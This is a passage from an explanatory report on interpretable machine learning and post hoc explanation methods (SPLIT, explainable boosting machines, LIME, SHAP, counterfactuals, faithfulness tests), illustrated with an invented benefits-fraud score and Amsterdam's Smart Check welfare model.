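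Most software builds decision trees greedily, choosing the question that looks best at each step and never going back. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that greedy trees are on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible trees, and 10 points less accurate on some datasets. A full search for the best tree is slow, but Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices reduce accuracy mostly near the top of the tree. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly through the first few questions while assuming greedy choices below them, then improves the lower branches separately. It is over 100 times faster than earlier full searches, with almost no loss of accuracy.

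Babbar and colleagues also cite research in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. Among trees with the same number of leaves, deep ones were easier to understand than shallow ones, so an office that limits only depth may do better to limit the number of leaves.

Decision trees and rule lists suit decisions where the outcome depends on a combination of facts and each person should get a short reason. They suit gradual effects less well. Both SPLIT and CORELS need yes-or-no features, so somebody has to divide income or age into bands first, and two people just either side of a cutoff may get different answers.

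### Explainable boosting machines

An additive model can follow a gradual effect, since it has a whole curve for each feature. The explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model mentioned in the previous section, also has terms for some pairs of features:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, f₁(x₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at this person's value, and f₁₂ is a grid for two features together. For yes-or-no outcomes, the total s is on a scale called log-odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a total of 0 means a probability of 50 percent.

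*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes how the software fits the curves. It trains a very small tree on one feature alone to reduce the model's remaining errors, then does the same with the next feature, cycling through all of them many times. The small trees for each feature add up to its curve. The software also picks out pairs of features that matter in combination. It repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the curves. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the order of the features hardly matters because each small tree makes only a slight correction.

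The reader sees a graph for each feature and a heat map for each pair of features. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, works through an example. The starting value is 0, the first curve gives −0.36, the second gives 0.13 and the pair gives 0.25. The paper gives the total as −0.02 and the prediction as "no". But the numbers add up to +0.02, a probability of 50.5 percent, so the prediction should be "yes". A reader can find this error by adding the numbers by hand, which would not be possible with Rotterdam's 500 trees.

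Log-odds are easy to misread as percentages. A contribution of 0.25 raises a probability of 50 percent to about 56 percent, but a probability of 4.7 percent to only about 6.0 percent.

The pair terms need care as well. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, explain that the software moves as much as possible out of the pairs and into the single curves. It also centres each curve so that its average is zero. If an explainable boosting machine learned the invented model's scores perfectly from equal numbers of all eight kinds of applicant, it would show these contributions (with no log-odds, because it predicts the score itself):

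| Term | Applicant with all three facts | Applicant with only a late report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Late report | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Change of address | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Earlier overpayment | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| Late report and change of address as a pair | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Score | 0.800 | 0.100 |

The second applicant's late report did not raise her score, because an applicant with none of the three facts also scores 0.1. Compared with that applicant, the late report raises its own row by 0.25 but lowers the pair's row by the same amount. An official who looked only at the second row would wrongly tell her that reporting late had raised her score. Each row is a comparison with the average applicant, so an official has to recalculate the whole score to write a letter that says what would have happened "if you had reported on time".

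These machines work well when an office has staff to study the curves and when features, such as income or age, have effects that change gradually. They are a poor choice for a form that a caseworker fills in at the counter.

### How readable models mislead

Two features often carry the same information, such as the number of addresses on file and the time at the current address. Bosschieter and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving an explainable boosting machine an exact copy of a feature. The model split the effect evenly between the two, so each looked half as important as the original had. Some other additive models are designed to assign the whole effect to one of the two. An official reading a feature importance chart could conclude from the boosting machine that neither feature matters much, or from one of the other models that only one does.

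Their remedy is to add the contributions of related features for each person, then average the absolute values of those sums. Suppose that two features each add 0.2 for half the applicants and subtract 0.2 for the rest, so each has an importance of 0.2. Their joint importance is 0.4 if they both add 0.2 for the same applicants, but zero if one adds 0.2 whenever the other subtracts 0.2. Someone still has to decide which features to group.

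A bump in a curve may also be noise. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain that calculating margins of error for these curves normally requires refitting the model many times, which makes it hard to know which features matter. They propose a method that needs less computation. An office that does not use it should at least refit the model on several samples and ignore bumps that do not appear consistently.

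A feature that correlates with a protected trait can stand in for it. The male 19-year-old in the rule list can see that his sex counted against him. If the developers had removed sex but kept a correlated feature, the effect might have remained and become harder to see. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) make this point about programmes for unemployed people in Switzerland in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, and add that interpretability does not guarantee fairness.

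Bearth and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting the features until they no longer reveal the protected trait, and then fitting a small tree. A question about "adjusted earnings" means nothing to a caseworker, so they translate the tree back into the original features. In their data, making the rule fairer lowered the average chance of employment only slightly, although some jobseekers gained and others lost. The translated tree may still raise objections. If the adjustment differs for men and women, one cut-off for adjusted earnings will usually correspond to two different cut-offs for actual earnings, which the office would have to defend in public.

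A readable type of model also becomes unreadable when it gets too big. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* stresses that the number of curves must stay small enough for people to grasp the model's overall strategy. Fifteen features form 105 possible pairs, and the 315 inputs Rotterdam used would form 49,455. Even 315 curves, one for each input, would be too many for an official to keep in mind.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

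Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine. The city began designing it in 2019. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city chose not to use more opaque types of model. Officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more errors among those they investigated. They expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

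The model's 15 features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The developers left out gender and nationality, and avoided proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

Late in 2021 the city presented the model to its Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected to the use of year of birth, and the developers removed it along with other features. But the council wanted the whole project stopped, and wrote in March 2022 that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

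The city went ahead and tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
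| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, but on the last, its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. When the share of applications worth investigating differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot treat the groups equally on all of these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

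The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and did the reverse among the remaining cases. In the old test data, this removed nearly all the gap in wrong flags by nationality. But it widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

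In the 2023 pilot, the reweighted model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

On its research site, the city reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports supports its account of the model's performance with a plausible cause, the low threshold, but the city's position on bias has some merit. Suppose that the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and that the model wrongly flagged 120 women and 98 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time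 in nine. If the model made twice as many wrong flags, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

Inconclusive was not good enough for Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible. He had made it a condition that the city could rule out discrimination, and in November 2023 he stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, with their own bias against women and Dutch nationals. (The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register marks the model as out of use but still lists its claims from before the pilot, including that the model judges applications better than staff do.)

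### What the curves could not repair

The readable model helped outsiders scrutinize it. The Participation Council could object to year of birth because it knew the features, and reporters could build a hypothetical applicant and see how the model scored her. But the city found the bias by counting wrong flags by group, which it could have done with a black box. Nationality was not a feature, so the model had no nationality curve to inspect.

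The city could have fixed the mistake with the threshold. About half of the training cases were worth investigating, but suppose that only 7 percent of live applications were, which was the caseworkers' flagging rate. If nothing else differed, an application with a score of 0.56 had only about a 9 percent chance of being worth investigating. For an even chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. In an explainable boosting machine, the same correction means subtracting about 2.6 from the starting value, with no change to the curves.

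The labels were a deeper problem. The city admitted that "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that staff had applied the label to about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 percent of Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more errors, or staff may have judged them more harshly. The curves would look the same in both cases, and counting wrong flags would not distinguish between them because staff also decided which flags were wrong.

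The model had also learned only from people already chosen for investigation, but it scored everyone who applied. Reweighting changes how much each past case counts, but it cannot add applicants who were never investigated. This may partly explain why the bias reversed, though neither the city nor the reporters established the cause. An office could collect better training data by investigating a small random sample of applicants and having two officials label each file independently. It would then have to justify the investigation to some people whom nobody suspected.

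## Explaining a black-box model after it is built

Suppose the office in the invented example still cannot see the model's formula but can run made-up applicants through it and read their scores. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations, the best-known post hoc explanations, need little more than this access. They all change the input and record what happens to the score. They can explain the same applicant's score differently even when nobody has made a mistake.

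This example uses the same applicant as before, who has a late income report (A), a recent change of address (B) and an earlier overpayment (C). The applicant's score of 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.5.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around a single case. The software works in four steps:

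1. It makes many altered copies of the case.
2. It runs the copies through the model and records their scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a sum with one coefficient per feature, to the scores of the copies.

The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

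Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty if g is complicated

Here f(z) is the model's score for the copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's score for it, and π(z) is the copy's weight.

The invented model allows only eight different copies. If each changed fact halves a copy's weight, and we leave out the penalty, the best fit is:

g = −0.12 + 0.33 × A + 0.33 × B + 0.20 × C

This gives the applicant a score of 0.74, close to 0.8. The coefficient for C is exactly right, but the two coefficients of 0.33 are compromises. Reporting on time would have lowered her score by 0.5, but it would have made no difference to an applicant who had not moved. A plain sum cannot represent an effect that depends on whether the applicant also moved, so LIME gives a coefficient between 0 and 0.5.

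The number depends on how quickly the weights fall. If each changed fact cuts the weight to a tenth, A and B get 0.45 each, and if all eight copies count equally, they get 0.25 each. Late reports and addresses have no natural definition of "near", so somebody has to choose one.

With more features there are too many possible copies to try, so LIME draws a random sample, and two runs on the same case can produce different coefficients. An office can enlarge the sample until the coefficients stay about the same from run to run. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) took this approach and used 3,000 copies per case for its tabular data.

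### Shapley values

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had earned them together. The tool SHAP applies his idea to models, treating the features as the players and the gap between the applicant's score and a reference case's score as the proceeds. SHAP needs a reference case because most models will not run with a feature missing, so removing the late report from the calculation means putting another value in its place.

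An analyst can calculate the values by hand by starting from the reference case, switching the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and noting how much each switch adds to the score. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

The reference case is an applicant with A = B = C = 0, who scores 0.1. If A comes before B, switching A adds nothing and switching B adds 0.5. If B comes first, switching A adds the 0.5. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so A and B both get 0.25. C always adds 0.20. The three values sum to 0.70, which is the difference between 0.1 and 0.8.

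Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in S and n is the total number of features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is what feature i then adds to the score. Here v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values.

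Each choice of v gives exactly one set of Shapley values. Vendors can truthfully call this a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't determine how to choose v, which includes choosing the reference case.

Exact calculation also takes much more computation as features are added, because each one doubles the number of sets. Seven features have 128 sets, Amsterdam's 15 would have had 32,768, and Rotterdam's 315 would have had about 10⁹⁵. For models with many features, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts that work only for certain kinds of model.

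### The choice of reference case

Now let the reference applicant also report late, so that A = 1 and the other two features are 0. She still scores 0.1. But she and the flagged applicant no longer differ on A, so A gets nothing and B gets the whole 0.50. The main stated reason is now the change of address alone, although the model and the flagged applicant are the same as before. The table adds two more reference cases:

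| Reference case | Its score | A: late report | B: change of address | C: overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Late report only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Late report and change of address | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average of all eight kinds of applicant | 0.325 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.10 |

Every row adds up correctly, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal which reference case the office used. The first row suits an applicant who wonders why the office flagged her rather than somebody with a clean record. If most applicants report late, the second row may be a fairer comparison with a typical applicant. The third row compares her with somebody the office also flags, which leaves the overpayment as the only reason, even though it made no difference to whether she was flagged. A letter that gives attributions should therefore name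 the comparison, for example "compared with an applicant who reported late but had not moved".

SHAP usually averages over many reference cases from the training data. This avoids choosing a single person as the reference, but it makes an applicant's explanation depend on who else is in the data. With Amsterdam's training data, SHAP would have compared each new applicant with people staff had already investigated, not with ordinary applicants.

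When features are correlated, the results also depend on how SHAP fills in missing features. Suppose the office also records changes of phone number, the formula ignores them, and the people who change number are exactly those who move. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. It would give the change of phone number as much credit as the change of address, because knowing either reveals the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. The alternative fills in values independently of the known ones, which avoids that problem but may give the model combinations that never occur in real life.

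### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, like those in the sample letter to the applicant earlier, does not divide up the score. It gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision:

Find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) < 0.5

Here x is the applicant's record and x′ is an altered version. The letter showed that changing either A or B would have been enough to avoid the flag, while changing C leaves a score of 0.6, which is still flagged. The invented model therefore has two equally small counterfactuals for her.

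This method needs a measure of distance, but no reference case. The office can count changes to yes-or-no features, but for income and length of residence somebody has to decide how many euros are equivalent to a month. That decision can determine which change the applicant reads about. Somebody must also exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger. The invented applicant can report on time in future, but it would be odd for a benefits office to advise people against moving house. If the letter has room for only one counterfactual, the office needs a rule for picking it.

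For a complicated model, search software may find a small change without proving that it is the smallest. Researchers in formal explainability use logic to get such proofs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the decision if they were free to vary. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Neither kind includes anything unnecessary. For the invented applicant, A and B are each a contrastive explanation, and the two together are the only abductive one. The full list of either kind can be worked out from the full list of the other. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the computation can be heavy.

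The methods give these accounts of the same flag:

| Method | What it tells the reader | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, weight halved per change | A simple formula that fits nearby cases | A 0.33, B 0.33, C 0.20 |
| Shapley values, reference case all zeros | Each feature's share of the gap from the reference case | A 0.25, B 0.25, C 0.20 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would have avoided the flag | Change A or change B |
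| Abductive explanation | The facts that were enough for the flag | A and B together |

Only the last row comes close to describing how the formula treats A and B. But a counterfactual has a practical advantage, because a tribunal with access to the model can check it by running one altered case. It may stop being true when the model changes, so an office that rebuilds its model every year, as Rotterdam did, may flag the same woman next year even if she reports on time.

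### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these tools. 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They were bothered when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

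The researchers turned these complaints into measures. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. The invented applicant's top two features are A and B when the reference case is all zeros, and B and C when the reference applicant reported late. The two explanations share one of their top two features, B, so feature agreement is 0.5.

They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how much a model's output changes when a feature changes slightly. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features than on the COMPAS data, which had seven. It was severe on news articles, where the features were words. For most pairs of methods, fewer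 than a tenth of the 11 most important words had the same position in both rankings. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

A benefits office usually uses tabular data, for which agreement was better than for text. Even so, a rank correlation averaged over a thousand people can hide individual letters that give the wrong main reason.

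### What practitioners do about it

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or say it depended. They picked SHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements where it was an option, and the gradient method Gradient × Input in 7.0 percent.

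Participants mostly gave reasons unrelated to the prediction in front of them. In a third of the responses, they cited the method's theory or how recently its paper had come out. In another 23 percent, they said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. In 32 percent, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. This last reason is the worrying one, because it means choosing an explanation for its plausibility. A caseworker who already suspects people who move often would prefer the explanation that attributes the prediction to a change of address, and would become more confident.

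Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. The paper's much-quoted finding that 86 percent relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do refers to 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it is notable that so few had a method.

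*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. In the invented model, LIME with equal weights and Shapley values with an all-zero reference case both give 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, yet neither result shows that a late report counts only if the applicant has also moved.

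### Equally good models, different explanations

Explanations can still disagree when an office uses only one method, because it could often have chosen another model that performed equally well. Li simulated credit scores from a known formula with four features and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. The average Shapley value for length of credit history should have been 31.25, but it ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across the models. Two of the models also reversed the order of the two least important features. That reversal is minor because the two features were almost tied, but the models disagreed even though the problem was easy, with a simple formula and unrelated features.

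In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 tree-based models on a harder task, predicting what a car will do in real traffic. The models' performance differed by no more than 2 percent, but the features that SHAP ranked highest differed significantly between them. They found the same problem in neural networks, and suggest that the ambiguity comes from the task, not just the type of model.

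This is a problem mainly for an office that treats a SHAP explanation as a finding about claimants ("people who move tend to commit fraud") when it describes only one of many possible models. SHAP may still have described each model accurately.

Some of this is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally good models each rely mainly on a different one. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one of them. The least harmful option is probably to give up completeness and report the two features as a tie or a group.

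### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone can tell from an attribution how the model would respond if a feature changed. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help her. Their answer applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference score. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference case to the actual one.

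Suppose somebody uses such an attribution to test whether the model behaves in a certain way near the applicant, such as whether its score rises with income. The theorem then gives a limit:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that the test reports no such behaviour when it is absent, each measured on the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which exactly meets the limit, so no test based on the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

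Suppose, for example, that a model's only feature is income, an applicant scores 0.6, and the average score is 0.4. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, +0.2. But the score could be rising with income at her level, or it could be falling there, with low scores at very different incomes bringing down the average. The attribution is +0.2 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether earning more would help.

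The theorem applies only if the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's and some of the reference data lie outside the range she is asking about. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to bend in different places, as neural networks are. If the office knows that its model is a plain weighted sum, attributions reveal how the score responds to a change in the feature. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so some attributions may still be useful in practice.

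Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the methods to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

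The theorem does not cover the invented model, whose features are all yes-or-no, but the same mistake is possible there. When the reference applicant has also reported late, A gets a value of 0. A reader would be likely to conclude that the late report did not matter, yet reporting on time would have avoided the flag. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which experienced researchers made this kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

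One proposed alternative is to choose a precise question about the model and then run it on enough altered cases to answer that question. In one example, checking whether a model was sensitive to small changes in any of ten features took about 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how steeply the output could change. The check raised no false alarms and caught more than 90 percent of the real sensitivities. A computer can easily do that many runs, and a question about a single yes-or-no fact needs only one.

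### Can Shapley values rank irrelevant features highly?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one, even when the calculation is exact. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant if it appears in none.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version of their earlier paper, has an example about a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For the others it predicts 0, except for arts students, who get 7 if they come from a city and 4 if they do not. Take an honours student from a city who studies science. The model predicts 1, and it would do so wherever she came from and whatever she studied. Only her honours status matters. But with the average of all 12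 kinds of student as the reference, Létoffé and colleagues calculate these Shapley values:

- Honours status: 0
- City household: 0.08
- Science: −0.50

Honours status gets zero because its effects cancel out. The average prediction is about 1.42, and learning first that she is an honours student lowers it to 1. If we already know that she studies science, the average is 0.5, and learning that she is an honours student raises it to 1.

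Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values correctly describe how each fact moves the prediction away from the average, and learning that a student does science does lower it a lot. They can add that nobody promised the values would identify the facts that guarantee the result. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that early advocates did promise something close to this, namely that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a value of zero. They cannot think of a meaning for such scores that would not mislead people. The arithmetic is sound, but an official who sees a bar chart with no bar for honours status will not think of averages over 12 kinds of student.

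Another reply is that the examples are contrived. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no model with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7 percent of these 65,534 models, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But each model has 16 inputs, so this figure overstates how common the problem is. Their counts suggest that it affected about 10 percent of all inputs, and that an irrelevant feature ranked first in only about 0.2 percent. Most of these models are also arbitrary patterns that no office would use.

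Huang and Marques-Silva's tests on published decision trees are therefore more informative. In a medical tree with nine features, such as neck stiffness and vomiting, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients, or 19.7 percent. The figure was about 17 percent in a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe. These percentages count every possible combination of features equally, including ones that may never occur, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower. Critics have also suggested using a single reference case instead of an average, but Huang and Marques-Silva report that this made the problem worse in their first experiments.

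Their group has since proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing v to reflect whether the features in S settle the decision, rather than the average score. In the simplest version, v(S) would be 1 if fixing those features guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. The invented applicant would then get 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, which is a good summary of why the office flagged her. These values would not explain well why she scored 0.8 rather than 0.6, which an office that can investigate only its highest scorers would also need to know. Other researchers have proposed different replacements, some of which *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) traces to measures of voting power.

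### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

These choices are manageable when everyone involved wants the same thing. A developer looking for a fault in her own model can try several methods and reference cases, keep those that lead her to the fault, and ignore the rest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg call this a cooperative context. They argue that most situations where the law requires an explanation are adversarial, because the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests.

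A claimant who appeals wants to overturn the decision, and the office usually wants to defend it. But the office or its vendor picks the model, the method of explanation, the reference case and the settings. As the invented model shows, several reasonable choices can produce different main reasons. An office would presumably rather cite a late report, which was the claimant's fault, than a change of address, which was not. If the office reports only the explanation that suits it, the claimant cannot easily prove that explanation wrong, because there is no agreed correct attribution to compare it with. Krishna and colleagues note that developers can also produce explanations that hide what a model relies on.

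Giving the claimant's expert access to the model would help, but it would also make the office's explanation less necessary, because the expert could run altered cases and test her suspicions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuited to the law's transparency duties, and that lawmakers should state the purpose of those duties, since other mechanisms will often serve it better.

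This argument is strong against attributions that the office chooses after a dispute has begun. It is weaker if a regulator has fixed the method and the reference case in advance, although the regulator's choice would still be one of several reasonable ones. It is weaker still for counterfactuals, if the claimant can choose the change and a tribunal can test it. The claimant could then ask to see what the model does with a record that differs only in the date of the income report, and the office would have no say in the comparison. If the office used an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, it could show the claimant that the 0.5 applies only to people who both report late and move.

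## Testing whether a feature explanation is faithful

An office with several explanations of the same flag will want to know which one reflects what the model did. Because there is no way to look this up, researchers change the model, the input or the training data and see whether the explanation fits what happens. A sensible auditor starts with a check that can only rule explanations out, then runs tests that compare them.

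### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this into a test. They replaced a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, explained the same input again, and compared the two explanations:

r = rank correlation between the explanations of the trained and the randomised model

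A method passes if r is near 0. If r is near 1, the method produces nearly the same explanation for a network that has learned nothing, so the explanation cannot reflect what the trained network learned.

Researchers tested heat maps for image classifiers by randomising layers of the network and checking whether the maps changed. Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers they randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted will easily believe that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

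In a second version of the test, researchers shuffle the labels in the training data and train a new model. If they assign diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stay the same, the explanations do not depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis. This version also works for models made of decision trees, such as Rotterdam's. An office could shuffle the outcomes of its past cases, retrain the model, and check whether "late income report" still ranked first in the explanations.

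The result of a faithfulness test can depend on small choices in how it is run. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) randomised the last layer of an image network and compared the integrated gradients explanations from before and after. The correlation was 0.18, but it was 0.61 when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

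Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test can also mislead in both directions. Pure noise passes easily because it correlates with nothing, while a faithful explanation may be right to stay partly the same. Researchers usually randomise from the top of the network down, which at first leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers ignore the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues tested explanations by covering parts of the image, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients.

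Researchers still use the test, now often with better controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on weather and climate models, randomised the weights five times and also compared the random models' explanations with one another and with the input. The comparison with the input detects explanations that merely copy it. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomising part of a model that identifies birds cut its accuracy from 92.0 to 1.5 percent, and the correlation fell from 1 to 0. The method clearly passed, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can pass both versions of the test and still be uninformative.

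LIME and SHAP should pass this test almost automatically, because they compute explanations from the model's scores. If the invented benefits formula were replaced with 0.4 − 0.1 × A + 0.3 × C, the applicant's Shapley values would change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to −0.1, 0 and 0.3. The test is more useful for checking a vendor's letter-writing software that prints "late income report" whatever the model does.

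### Removing or keeping the named features

The next tests leave the model alone and change the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that highlight words in a text, and both work equally well for facts in a file:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named features)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the named features)

Here s(x) is the model's score for the case. If the named features mattered, removing them should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they were enough, keeping only them should preserve the score, so low sufficiency is good. (The name is unfortunate, since a low number means that the features do suffice.)

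DeYoung and colleagues compared several methods with a random ordering of the words. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, attention weights 0.105 and the random ordering 0.081. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked as important, but had lower comprehensiveness. Anyone who chose the method with the more sensible-looking highlights would have picked the one that was less faithful by this measure.

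For the invented applicant, "removing" a fact means setting it to 0. Suppose one letter gives the late report and the change of address (A and B) as the reasons for her score of 0.8, while another gives the late report and the earlier overpayment (A and C):

| Named reasons | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
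| A and C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

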